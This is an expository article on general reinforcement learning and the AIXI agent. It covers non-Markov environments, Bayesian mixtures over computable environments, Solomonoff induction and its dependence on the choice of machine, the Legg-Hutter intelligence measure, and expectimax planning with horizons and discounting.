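# AIXI and universal agents in general reinforcement learning: planning, non-Markov environments and the agent's own actions

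## Agents, environments and histories without the Markov assumption

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Most of its theory assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its current situation and that no mistake is final. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions and studies agents that act on the full record of what they have done and observed, in environments about which the theory assumes very little. Its central example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI weights every computable environment by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it to work out what an agent without computational limits could and could not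 achieve. Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a recent textbook on the subject.

### The interaction loop

At each step t, the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The theory usually assumes that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite.

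The history h = a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives, for every history, the probability π(a | h) of each next action. An environment ν gives, for every history and next action, the probability ν(e | h a) of each next percept, and μ is the true environment. Both the policy and the environment may depend on the whole history in any way. A policy therefore includes whatever learning the agent does. An agent that changes its habits after a thousand steps has followed one policy throughout, which treats long histories differently from short ones.

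A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. Multiply the terms in the order in which things happen:

ν^π(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = π(a_1) · ν(e_1 | a_1) · π(a_2 | a_1 e_1) · ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · …

and so on up to step t. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regroup this as one product that contains only policy terms and another that contains only environment terms. The environment terms take the actions as inputs and assign them no probability. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction with demonstrations, warns readers about exactly this: an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, even though the notation makes it look like one.

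The agent's goal is to collect reward, but over an endless interaction the total may be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount. Fix a number γ between 0 and 1 and let each further step of delay multiply a reward's weight by γ. After a history of t steps, the return is

R_t = (1−γ) · (r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …),

where the factor 1−γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The value V_ν^π(h) is the expected return from history h when policy π acts in environment ν. The action-value Q_ν^π(h, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent has to look. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, and researchers call such a cut-off the effective horizon. Other discount schemes exist, including some whose horizon lengthens as the agent ages.

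### What the textbook assumptions exclude

The Markov assumption is that the next percept depends only on the current observation and action:

ν(e | h a) = ν(e | o a), where o is the last observation in h.

An environment that satisfies the Markov assumption is a Markov decision process. Textbooks call its observation the state because it contains everything relevant. Leike's definition uses one rule for all time steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) lets the rule of a Markovian environment change from step to step, and calls the environment stationary if the rule stays the same.

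In Leike's formal definition, a decision process is ergodic if, under *every* policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite. A weaker condition, which Leike calls weak communication, requires only that for any two states *some* policy gets from one to the other in finite expected time. A building in which the agent can stand still forever is not ergodic, because the policy of standing still never reaches the next room. Informally, Leike describes ergodicity as the agent being able to recover from any mistake, and that is the part of the assumption that matters most here.

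Both assumptions are reasonable in some environments, but small changes can break either one. Most games for the Atari 2600 console, a standard test for learning algorithms, are Markov decision processes when the last four screen frames count as a single observation, and an agent that loses can play again.

In a simple non-Markov environment, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of five rooms that all give it the same observation. It can step left, step right, wait, or press a button that yields a reward only in the third room. Since the observation doesn't reveal which room the agent is in, the agent needs its earlier moves to predict what the button will do. Remembering the last ten or even hundred steps may not be enough, because the agent may have spent all of them waiting. It has to keep track of its position as it moves. Leike's everyday example is a shopper who has to remember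 in the supermarket what is missing at home.

A failure of the Markov assumption always matters for prediction, but it need not affect how well an agent can act. Suppose an environment has two actions, left and right, and a blank observation, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its action of two steps ago. This also violates the Markov assumption, though a memory of two steps is enough to restore it. (Hutter calls such cases lth-order Markovian, here with l = 3 because his window of l past steps leaves out the earliest step's action.) An agent with no memory can still act optimally from the start by always going left. If the reward instead comes for doing the opposite of two steps ago, the agent needs memory to follow an optimal sequence such as left, left, right, right, left, left and so on. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random with equal odds, which earns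 half the reward on average.

Irreversible mistakes are possible even in Markov environments, as an example of Hutter's shows. The agent's first action is 0 or 1. One leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every later reward is 0, and no action leads out of either. This environment is Markov but not ergodic, because hell is a trap where no later action can recover the lost reward. Swapping the two actions gives a second such environment, and an agent that does not know which one it faces cannot do well in both, which limits the performance guarantees any theory can give for a learning agent.

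The last case is an opponent who learns. Suppose the agent picks heads or tails each round and wins if the opponent guesses wrong. The opponent guesses whichever side the agent has picked more often so far, or heads on a tie. No fixed window of recent rounds determines the next guess, because fifty tails in a row may or may not outnumber the heads from earlier in the game. The difference between the two counts also has no upper limit, so no finite set of states describes the opponent completely.

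To the agent, such an environment seems to keep changing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that standard algorithms perform badly against other learners because they improve a policy using past data, which is out of date. But the opponent follows one fixed rule when its behavior is written as a function of the whole history. Meulemans and colleagues combine the rules of all the other agents with the surrounding world into what they call a personal environment for each agent, which is an ordinary ν in the sense above. The same example shows an asymmetry that Leike notes in the textbook picture. A learning agent acts on its history, so it is not Markov, and a Markov environment therefore cannot contain another agent like it.

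### The Bellman equations over histories

Textbook algorithms rest on the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. One might expect them to fail along with the Markov assumption. They survive, with histories in place of states:

V_ν^π(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Q_ν^π(h, a)

Q_ν^π(h, a) = Σ_e ν(e | h a) · [(1−γ) r + γ V_ν^π(h a e)]

Here r is the reward inside the percept e. The equations follow from splitting the return into the next reward and the return after it, R_t = (1−γ) r_{t+1} + γ R_{t+1}, and taking expectations of both sides given h. No step assumes that two histories with the same last observation have the same future.

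The environment that rewards repetition makes a good check. Let γ = 0.9 and let the policy be to go left always. The observation is blank throughout, yet the value depends on the last two actions:

| Last but one action | Last action | Rewards that follow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| left | right | 1, 0, 1, 1, … | 0.91 |
| right | left | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.9 |
| right | right | 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 0.81 |

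After "right, right", the next step gives no reward and leads to "right, left", so the Bellman equation gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as in the table. An algorithm that stored one value per observation would have to replace all four values with a single number.

Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the value of the best possible behaviour, V_ν^∗(h) = max_a Q_ν^∗(h, a). If there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, then every environment has a policy that attains this maximum after every history. Leike takes this result from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter.

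### Why calling a history a state gains nothing

Every environment becomes a Markov decision process if we treat the whole history as the state, because the next history depends only on the present history, the action and the new percept. Hutter uses this construction to relate his theory to the Bellman equations. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) writes it as a matrix with a row and a column for every history. The entry for moving from h to h′ under action a is the probability of observation o if h′ is h followed by a and o, and zero otherwise.

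Histories only grow, so if each history is treated as a state, the process never returns to a state it has left. In Hutter's words, every state "occurs at most once in the lifetime of the system". Learning algorithms for Markov decision processes try an action in a state, see what follows, and refine the estimate the next time they are in that state. If there is no next time, an estimate for one history is useless for every other. The number of histories also quickly becomes too large to handle. With two actions and two percepts there are 4^t histories of length t, which is more than a trillion after 20 steps. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that even finite sets of actions and percepts give infinitely many "states".

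The formal guarantees fail in the same way. Leike reports a bound that Auer and colleagues proved in 2009 for ergodic processes with S states and A actions. After t steps, their algorithm has lost at most on the order of d·S·√(A·t) in reward compared with the best policy, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the average number of steps a policy needs to get from one state to another. If the states are histories, the bound no longer limits the loss. S is then infinite, and so is d, because no policy leads from a history back to an earlier one.

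Even single percepts may never repeat. Hutter considers an agent with a video camera for input, a lifetime of at most about 2^32 steps, and about 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent has to apply what it learns in one situation to different ones. Either it starts with beliefs about which environments are plausible, as AIXI does with its mixture environment, or it compresses histories into a smaller set of states that recur.

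### The place of the framework among decision processes

The partially observable Markov decision process lies between the textbook model and the fully general one. It has a hidden state that obeys the Markov assumption, so the current hidden state and the action determine the probabilities of the next hidden state. That next state determines the probabilities of the percept, which is all the agent sees. If the set of hidden states may be infinite, the model covers every environment, since the hidden state can be the history itself.

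| Class of environment | What fixes the chances of the next percept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | the action alone | slot machines with fixed odds |
| Markov decision process | the last observation and the action | heaven and hell |
| Partially observable, finitely many states | a hidden state from a finite set, and the action | the corridor; the two-step rule |
| Partially observable, infinitely many states | at worst the whole history, and the action | the opponent with a tally |

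Each class in the table contains the one above it. General reinforcement learning studies the class in the last row and does not assume ergodicity. Leike drops the assumptions of full observability, finitely many states and ergodicity. He keeps the assumption of computability, which means that some program can calculate the environment's probabilities. He thinks this is a mild restriction, because nothing in current physics suggests that the universe is uncomputable.

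The difference between the rows matters in practice for continual learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, adopt Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning". A finite Markov decision process never meets this definition, because it has a fixed optimal rule from states to actions, and an agent that has found the rule can stop learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the standard model contradicts the purpose of the research. They add that hidden states alone would not fix this, because they object to the assumptions that usually come with the model, above all ergodicity. Their example is the reader, who can never return to the state of not having read the sentence.

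This goes slightly too far for finite models with hidden states. Suppose two slot machines, one good and one bad, keep swapping places at random moments. Two hidden states describe the situation completely, yet the best player never stops checking which machine is good. But that is the only fact the player has to track, and once it knows how often the machines swap, its method of tracking never changes. Finite models miss the open-ended case, in which there are always new things to learn. Some of these new things result from the agent's own actions. Behdin and colleagues mention recommendation systems that alter the tastes they are meant to serve, and the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. In 2021 Lyft deployed a matching system that keeps learning from live results, and the company's engineers credit it with more than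 $30 million of extra revenue a year. That is decent evidence for learning after deployment, but it does not prove that a richer finite model would have failed.

Bowling and Elelimy start from an environment of the same form as ν, a function from histories and actions to probabilities of observations, but they judge agents differently. They treat each history the agent reaches as the beginning of a new world and ask how much the agent would have gained from a systematic change to its policy, averaged over the worlds it actually met. An agent for which this gain shrinks to zero is "hindsight rational". The theory of universal agents still judges agents by expected value. It can do so because each environment still has an optimal policy when policies may depend on the whole history, although there is no longer a finite table of states and actions that would let learning end. Behdin and colleagues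 also give a second reason for endless learning, which is that real agents are too small to represent the world they live in. That reason does not apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computation by definition.

This framework keeps one textbook assumption, that the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. The probability of a history is a product of policy terms and environment terms, and the policy and environment are each fixed and can be chosen independently. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is often false of agents in the real world, which are physical parts of their environment and are computed by it.

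## AIXI and the universal mixture of environments

AIXI is defined with this separation, but the agent does not know which environment it is in. It uses Bayesian inference, starting with a degree of belief in each candidate environment and revising these beliefs as percepts arrive. The name AIXI joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for the mixture of environments.

### Acting on a weighted list of environments

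Take a countable class of environments, meaning one whose members can carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Give each environment a prior weight w(ν) > 0, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and let w(ν | h) be its weight after history h. The mixture environment ξ gives the next percept the probability

ξ(e | h a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a).

When percept e arrives, Bayes' rule changes each weight to

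w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a).

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. If it gave the percept probability zero, its weight becomes zero and stays there. The agent's choice of action does not count as evidence about the environment. Bayes' rule for the whole step multiplies each weight by π(a | h) · ν(e | h a), but the policy term π(a | h) is the same for every ν and cancels.

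The mixture has the same form as any other environment, so the earlier definitions of value apply to it unchanged. Because expectations are linear, its value is the weighted average

V_ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V_ν^π(h).

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises this average by taking an action with the highest Q_ξ^∗(h, a) after every history. Its expected value is often lower than what an informed agent could get, because the same policy has to serve for all the candidate environments. Suppose one of actions 0 and 1 leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent gives equal weight to both arrangements. An agent that knew the arrangement would get a value of 1, while the Bayes-optimal agent can expect only 1/2.

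To illustrate the updating, suppose there are two possible observations and only two candidate environments. One behaves like a fair coin, has a 3-bit program and assigns probability 1/2 to each percept. The other is deterministic, has a 5-bit program and assigns probability 1 to every percept that actually arrives. If an environment's initial weight is 2 to the power of minus its program length, the coin starts with 1/8 and the deterministic environment with 1/32.

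| Percepts so far | Weights before rescaling (coin, deterministic) | Odds | Probability under ξ of the next percept in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8, 1/32 | 4 to 1 for the coin | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1/16, 1/32 | 2 to 1 for the coin | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/32, 1/32 | even | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/64, 1/32 | 2 to 1 against the coin | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1/8192, 1/32 | 256 to 1 against the coin | 0.998 |

The deterministic environment's program is two bits longer than the coin's, so its prior weight is a quarter as large, and two correct percepts make the weights equal. Suppose that at each step the agent can bet on the pattern, for a reward of 1 if it holds and 0 if not, or pass for a guaranteed reward of 0.7. It sees the observation either way. The Bayes-optimal agent passes twice and then bets for as long as the pattern lasts. If the pattern breaks, only the coin environment remains possible, and the agent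 passes from then on.

In this example the agent learns the same thing whatever it does. In general its actions affect what it learns, and the formula accounts for this because the value of an action under ξ includes the reward from better choices that the resulting percept would make possible.

### From two environments to all computable ones

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting sequences by weighting hypotheses according to program length. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) lists the three tasks on which he tried the idea: coin-like sequences, sequences with constraints on their symbols, and the grammar of a simple language. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) recounts that his presentation was not fully rigorous and that Leonid Levin supplied the formal framework in 1970 and 1971. Hutter added actions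 and rewards to obtain AIXI, developed the theory in a 2005 book, and wrote the 2024 textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as a union of older ideas: keeping every hypothesis that fits the data (Epicurus), preferring the simple ones (Ockham), updating by Bayes' rule, and planning with Bellman's equation.

To make "simple" exact, the theory uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine U can run any other machine if its input begins with a description of that machine, much as an interpreter runs programs in another language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A trillion zeros have low complexity,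 because a short loop prints them. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. For an environment, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for its probabilities, and the universal prior is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 provided that no valid program is the beginning of another.

The natural class would be all computable environments. That class is countable, but no program can list exactly its members, because no general method can tell which programs will keep producing output forever. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a related obstacle in 1963. If a computable predictor eventually predicted every computable sequence correctly, a second program could run it and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but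 the predictor never learns to predict it. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence must therefore be incomputable.

Levin's solution was to enlarge the class. A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces approximations to it that only ever rise and that tend to the true value, though the program never reveals how close it has come. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may fall short of one:

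Σ_e ν(e | h a) ≤ 1.

The shortfall in probability arises because a program may stop producing output. (A later section covers the proposal to interpret the missing probability as the agent's death.) A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture is also lower semicomputable, so the probabilities it assigns to whole percept sequences can be approximated from below. A prediction of the next percept is a ratio of two such probabilities. This ratio can go up or down as the two approximations rise, so the predictions are only limit-computable.

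Sterkenburg doubts that enlarging the class gains much, as the resulting predictor is still incomputable. If incomputable predictors are acceptable, a plain mixture over the computable measures would do, since it converges just as well and its probabilities add up to one. This is a fair complaint about the philosophy, but the enlarged class has one technical advantage for AIXI because its mixture can at least be approximated.

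The universal mixture also has a second form, which dispenses with the list of environments. Let q be a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and let ℓ(q) be its length. Then

ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q that print e_1 … e_t when given a_1 … a_t.

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. An equivalent definition is the probability that U prints these percepts when it is fed coin flips instead of a program. The two forms are related because a random program begins with the description of any given machine with a fixed probability, and the remaining random bits can serve as that machine's source of noise. Unpredictable environments therefore need no special treatment, even though each q is deterministic. For sequences without actions, Sterkenburg cites a theorem that the two definitions yield the same family of priors as U ranges over the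 universal machines and w over the computable weightings.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this ξ. In the program form, it considers every program q that would have printed the percepts so far, and follows the policy π with the highest total Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V_q^π(h). In this form, AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with the history. Hutter calls the model parameter-free, but it requires choosing a horizon, the sets of actions and percepts, and the machine U. He thinks only the horizon matters much.

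### What the convergence theorems cover

The convergence results depend on one inequality. If the true environment μ is in the class, which is the simplest case of a grain of truth, every sequence of percepts has at least w(μ) times as much probability under the mixture ξ as under μ. This holds because ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) · μ.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ, then the predictions of ξ approach those of μ with μ-probability 1, both for the next percept and for those further ahead. According to Leike, this means that Solomonoff's prior converges to the correct belief about any hypothesis when a computable measure generates the data. Convergence is not guaranteed for a coin whose fixed bias is an incomputable number.

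The 1962 theorem says nothing about speed. Solomonoff proved a bound in 1978 that does. For sequences of bits x_1 x_2 …,

Σ_t E[(ξ(0 | x_1 … x_{t−1}) − μ(0 | x_1 … x_{t−1}))²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ)),

where the sum runs over all time steps and the expectation is over sequences from μ. With the universal prior, the right-hand side is about 0.35 times K(μ). If μ has a 100-bit program, the expected squared errors add up to no more than about 35 over an infinite future, so an error larger than 0.1 can occur on average at no more than about 3,500 steps. In the coin example, the deterministic environment had a rescaled weight of 1/5. The bound is then 0.80, and the squared errors actually add up to about 0.38.

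Hutter shows that when the probabilities are used only for prediction and the predictions do not affect the sequence, the universal predictor's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows μ by at most 2k + 2√(Lk), where k is ln 2 times K(μ) and L is the informed predictor's expected loss. The universal predictor's average loss per step therefore approaches the best possible.

The same convergence holds when the environment responds to the agent's actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators" in the proof. But the theorem then covers only the actions that the agent takes. Suppose two environments respond to "left" in the same way, but "right" always yields a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the agent always goes left, each percept has the same probability in both environments, so the agent never changes the odds it assigns to them. It predicts the results of going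 left perfectly but learns nothing about "right", however long it runs.

Because of this gap, accurate prediction does not guarantee good action. To choose as an informed agent would, AIXI needs correct beliefs about every action it considers, including those it rejects. Hutter calls an environment uniform if the prediction error for every alternative action is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. He expects AIXI's significant mistakes to become rare in uniform environments when the horizon is bounded, but notes that some relevant environments are not uniform.

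### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from definitions by psychologists and condense them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π,

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This condition replaces discounting, so V is here the plain expected sum of rewards.

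The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, taking the best action 90 per cent of the time and acting at random otherwise. A version that remembers two steps scores higher still, because it can also exploit an environment that rewards alternating between two actions.

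AIXI has the highest possible score because of how Υ and AIXI are defined. By the averaging formula above, Υ(π) is the value of π under the mixture before anything has happened, and AIXI is the policy that maximises that value, given the same class of environments and the same way of counting reward. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents by expected reward under ξ, a ranking Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter early version of their work, describes Υ as a variant of that ranking.

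The measure also rewards good bets, even when they turn out badly. In an example from the 2007 paper, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because the simplest hypothesis that fits the first twelve rounds supports it. Their case therefore depends on the claim that simple hypotheses deserve more belief. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, treats universal AI as the theoretically well-understood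 endpoint of machine intelligence.

### Simple in which language?

Program length depends on the programming language, and so on the choice of U. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. If a c-bit interpreter lets machine U′ run programs written for U, then every string's complexity on U′ is at most c bits more than its complexity on U. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines.

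But c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. Suppose that in another language the coin still takes 3 bits and the deterministic environment takes 25. The initial odds are then about 4.2 million to 1 in favor of the coin, and they become even after 22 percepts instead of two. This problem can arise in any language, because for any given rule there is a universal machine that makes it short. Legg and Hutter point out that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule 2k and the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58 as the next number. On a machine with a built-in one-bit name for the polynomial, 58 is a simpler prediction than 10.

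Sterkenburg takes the objection further. The invariance theorem compares two fixed machines as the data grow. If the data are fixed and the machines vary, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give to the same sequence can be arbitrarily large or small. He also argues that the convergence proofs do not depend on simplicity, because they need only the inequality between ξ and μ, which holds for any positive weights.

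A partial answer is that, as Leike notes, Solomonoff's predictor succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of universal machine. An unlucky choice that adds c bits to K(μ) raises the bound on total squared error by a fixed amount, about 0.35 · c. But this is little help to someone who cares about the next hundred predictions. The philosopher Sven Neth raised a further difficulty in 2023, which Sterkenburg takes up. If defenders respond to the objection that the predictor is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, the long-run argument fails, because two such approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

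Legg and Hutter concede that their measure of intelligence has the same problem, since the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest restricting the choice to machines with few states and symbols, but admit that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine.

### Simplicity relative to what the agent already has

In a recent reply, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give up on absolute simplicity and agree that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They also argue that a learner needs such a preference and cannot justify it from experience. Their example is an unknown function from the integers 0 to 18 to the same set, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth give each possible value for f(0), so the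 known values alone do not favour any prediction. Past success with simple functions does not justify the preference either, because predicting which kind of function comes next is a problem of the same form.

They propose to replace simplicity with accessibility. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. They formalise this with a universal machine that has an extra input tape q, which holds everything already available to the learner, such as a snapshot of the web. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q prints data that begin with x. Any programming language the learner has is on the tape, so a program that uses it needs only enough extra bits to point to it.

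Their main theorem compares M^q with an arbitrary rival predictor p. Both pay a loss at each step equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. For any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant.

I^q(p : x) is the number of bits saved in describing x by having p's code as well as q. A rival can predict much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks, as a program with next year's sports results written into it would. A second theorem shows that no short procedure, even a randomised one, can be expected to produce such a rival from q. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude only that no realistic alternative is substantially better than M^q, which could still be inaccurate.

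This answers only part of the objection, because the dependence on the machine remains. The paper grants that with a finite amount of information in q, the construction is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. The construction does make real progress by giving a reason to choose one machine over another. A language with a one-bit name for the quartic polynomial is no longer as good as any other, because a learner who started without that language would have to use bits to describe it. There is still a base machine underneath q, and its constants enter every bound, but the paper argues that people could agree on a machine that keeps them small.

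The available information does not fix a unique prior either, because predictions depend on whether that information is treated as the beginning of the sequence or placed on the tape q. Suppose the learner has seen a long run of zeros. If the run is the beginning of the sequence to be predicted, the probability that the next symbol is a one tends to zero as the run gets longer. If the run is on q and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run is. Both choices are reasonable because they protect against different rivals, but the phrase "relative to what is already known" is compatible with either.

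The theorem also holds only for logarithmic loss, where a predictor can hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If it must predict 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, and both are short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires M^q, which is incomputable. They leave a general bound to future work.

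For AIXI, the more serious limit is that these theorems are about prediction, while an agent's actions also determine which data it sees. In the example of "left" and "right", an agent that wrongly believes "right" is worthless and never tries it incurs no logarithmic loss for the error. A regret bound on predictions therefore cannot rule out priors that make AIXI behave badly in this way, and a later section describes such priors. The reply makes the choice of language much less arbitrary for a forecaster, but an unfortunate choice can still do lasting harm to an agent, because the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

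## Planning, horizons and the cost of computing AIXI

Whether AIXI collects the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief depends on how it plans. It has no separate rule for exploring, so it tries an unfamiliar action only when the reward it expects to gain from the resulting knowledge exceeds the reward it expects to lose by trying the action. To compare the two, it has to consider every course the next steps could take. This planning and the mixture ξ itself are the two reasons AIXI is so hard to compute.

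### The expectimax tree

Suppose for now that the agent wants the largest plain sum of its next m rewards. Let V_m(h) be the highest expected sum it can get from history h under ξ. Then

V_m(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h a) · [r + V_{m−1}(h a e)], with V_0(h) = 0.

Substituting the formula into itself until no steps remain gives the action that AIXI takes after t steps:

a_{t+1} = argmax_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} max_{a_{t+2}} Σ_{e_{t+2}} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{e_{t+m}} (r_{t+1} + … + r_{t+m}) · ξ(e_{t+1} … e_{t+m} | h, a_{t+1} … a_{t+m}).

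This calculation is called expectimax. It uses a tree whose root is the current history. The root has one branch for each action, each of these has one branch for each percept, and so on for m steps. The calculation runs from the leaves back to the root, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over actions.

Hutter points out that the maxima over actions and the averages over percepts must follow the order in which the actions and percepts occur. If all the maxima came first, the agent would choose its whole list of actions in advance, without reacting to what it sees, and if all the averages came first, it would know every percept before acting.

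The agent's beliefs also change inside the tree. At the first layer, ξ(e | h a) uses the weights w(ν | h). One layer down, the prediction uses w(ν | h a e), the weights the agent would have if it had taken action a and received e. In the program form of ξ this happens automatically, because a program contributes nothing to a branch that contradicts its output.

With |A| actions and |E| percepts, each step multiplies the number of branches by |A| · |E|, so a tree that looks m steps ahead has (|A| · |E|)^m leaves. For two actions and two percepts, that is about a million leaves at ten steps. For four actions and 65,536 percepts, it is about 4.7 × 10^21 at only four steps.

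### Exploration as part of a plan

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to the case where it gives 1. B's expected reward is 0.25, so an agent that looks one step ahead chooses A.

One trial of B reveals which case holds. If B is good, the agent stays with it and collects m. If not, it has lost one step and collects 0.6 on each of the remaining m − 1. Trying B first is therefore worth

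¼ · m + ¾ · 0.6 · (m − 1) = 0.7m − 0.45,

compared with 0.6m for always choosing A. The agent tries B only if 0.1m exceeds 0.45, which requires a horizon of at least 5.

| Horizon m | Always A | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.55 |
| 100 | 60 | 69.55 |

The advantage at m = 5 comes entirely from revising beliefs inside the tree. An agent that had to fix all five actions in advance could do no better than choosing A every time, which earns 3.0, while one that knew from the start whether B was good would expect to earn 3.5.

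The horizon needed depends on the prior. If the good case has probability p, trying B increases expected total reward only when m > 1.5 · (1 − p)/p. For p = 1/100, the horizon must be at least 149. When p is small, each extra bit in the program for "B is good" halves p and so roughly doubles the required horizon. An unlucky choice of programming language can therefore stop AIXI from ever trying B. A failed trial wastes only one step here, but a later section changes the example so that the damage is permanent.

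### Horizons, discounting and consistent plans

The right horizon depends on the environment. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the agent is rewarded only for winning, at the end of each game. An agent that maximises only the next reward plays very badly, and the horizon has to be much longer than a typical game. If the games are independent, any horizon that always reaches the end of the current game leads to the same moves.

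A horizon can be a fixed lifetime of m steps, so that the agent looks m − t steps ahead after t steps, or it can move with the agent and always cover the next m steps. A moving horizon can make the agent postpone a reward forever. Suppose a button gives a single reward, worth 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses it at step n. An agent whose horizon always covers the current step and the next waits at step n, because pressing at step n + 1 gives a larger reward. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never presses the button. An agent with a fixed lifetime presses it at the last step.

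An agent's plans are time-inconsistent if they change even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

Geometric discounting avoids the defect. With γ = 0.9, the agent presses the button at step 4, for a prize of 0.75, and it plans this from the start. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme in which a reward's weight depends only on its delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends his result to weights that may also depend on the agent's age. In general, a scheme is consistent exactly when the relative weights of any two future rewards stay the same as time passes. If a reward at step 100 counts twice as much as one at step 200 when the agent starts, it must still count twice as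 much at step 99. The paper also shows that small violations cause only small regret about later changes of plan, and it considers how an agent should act if it knows its preferences will change.

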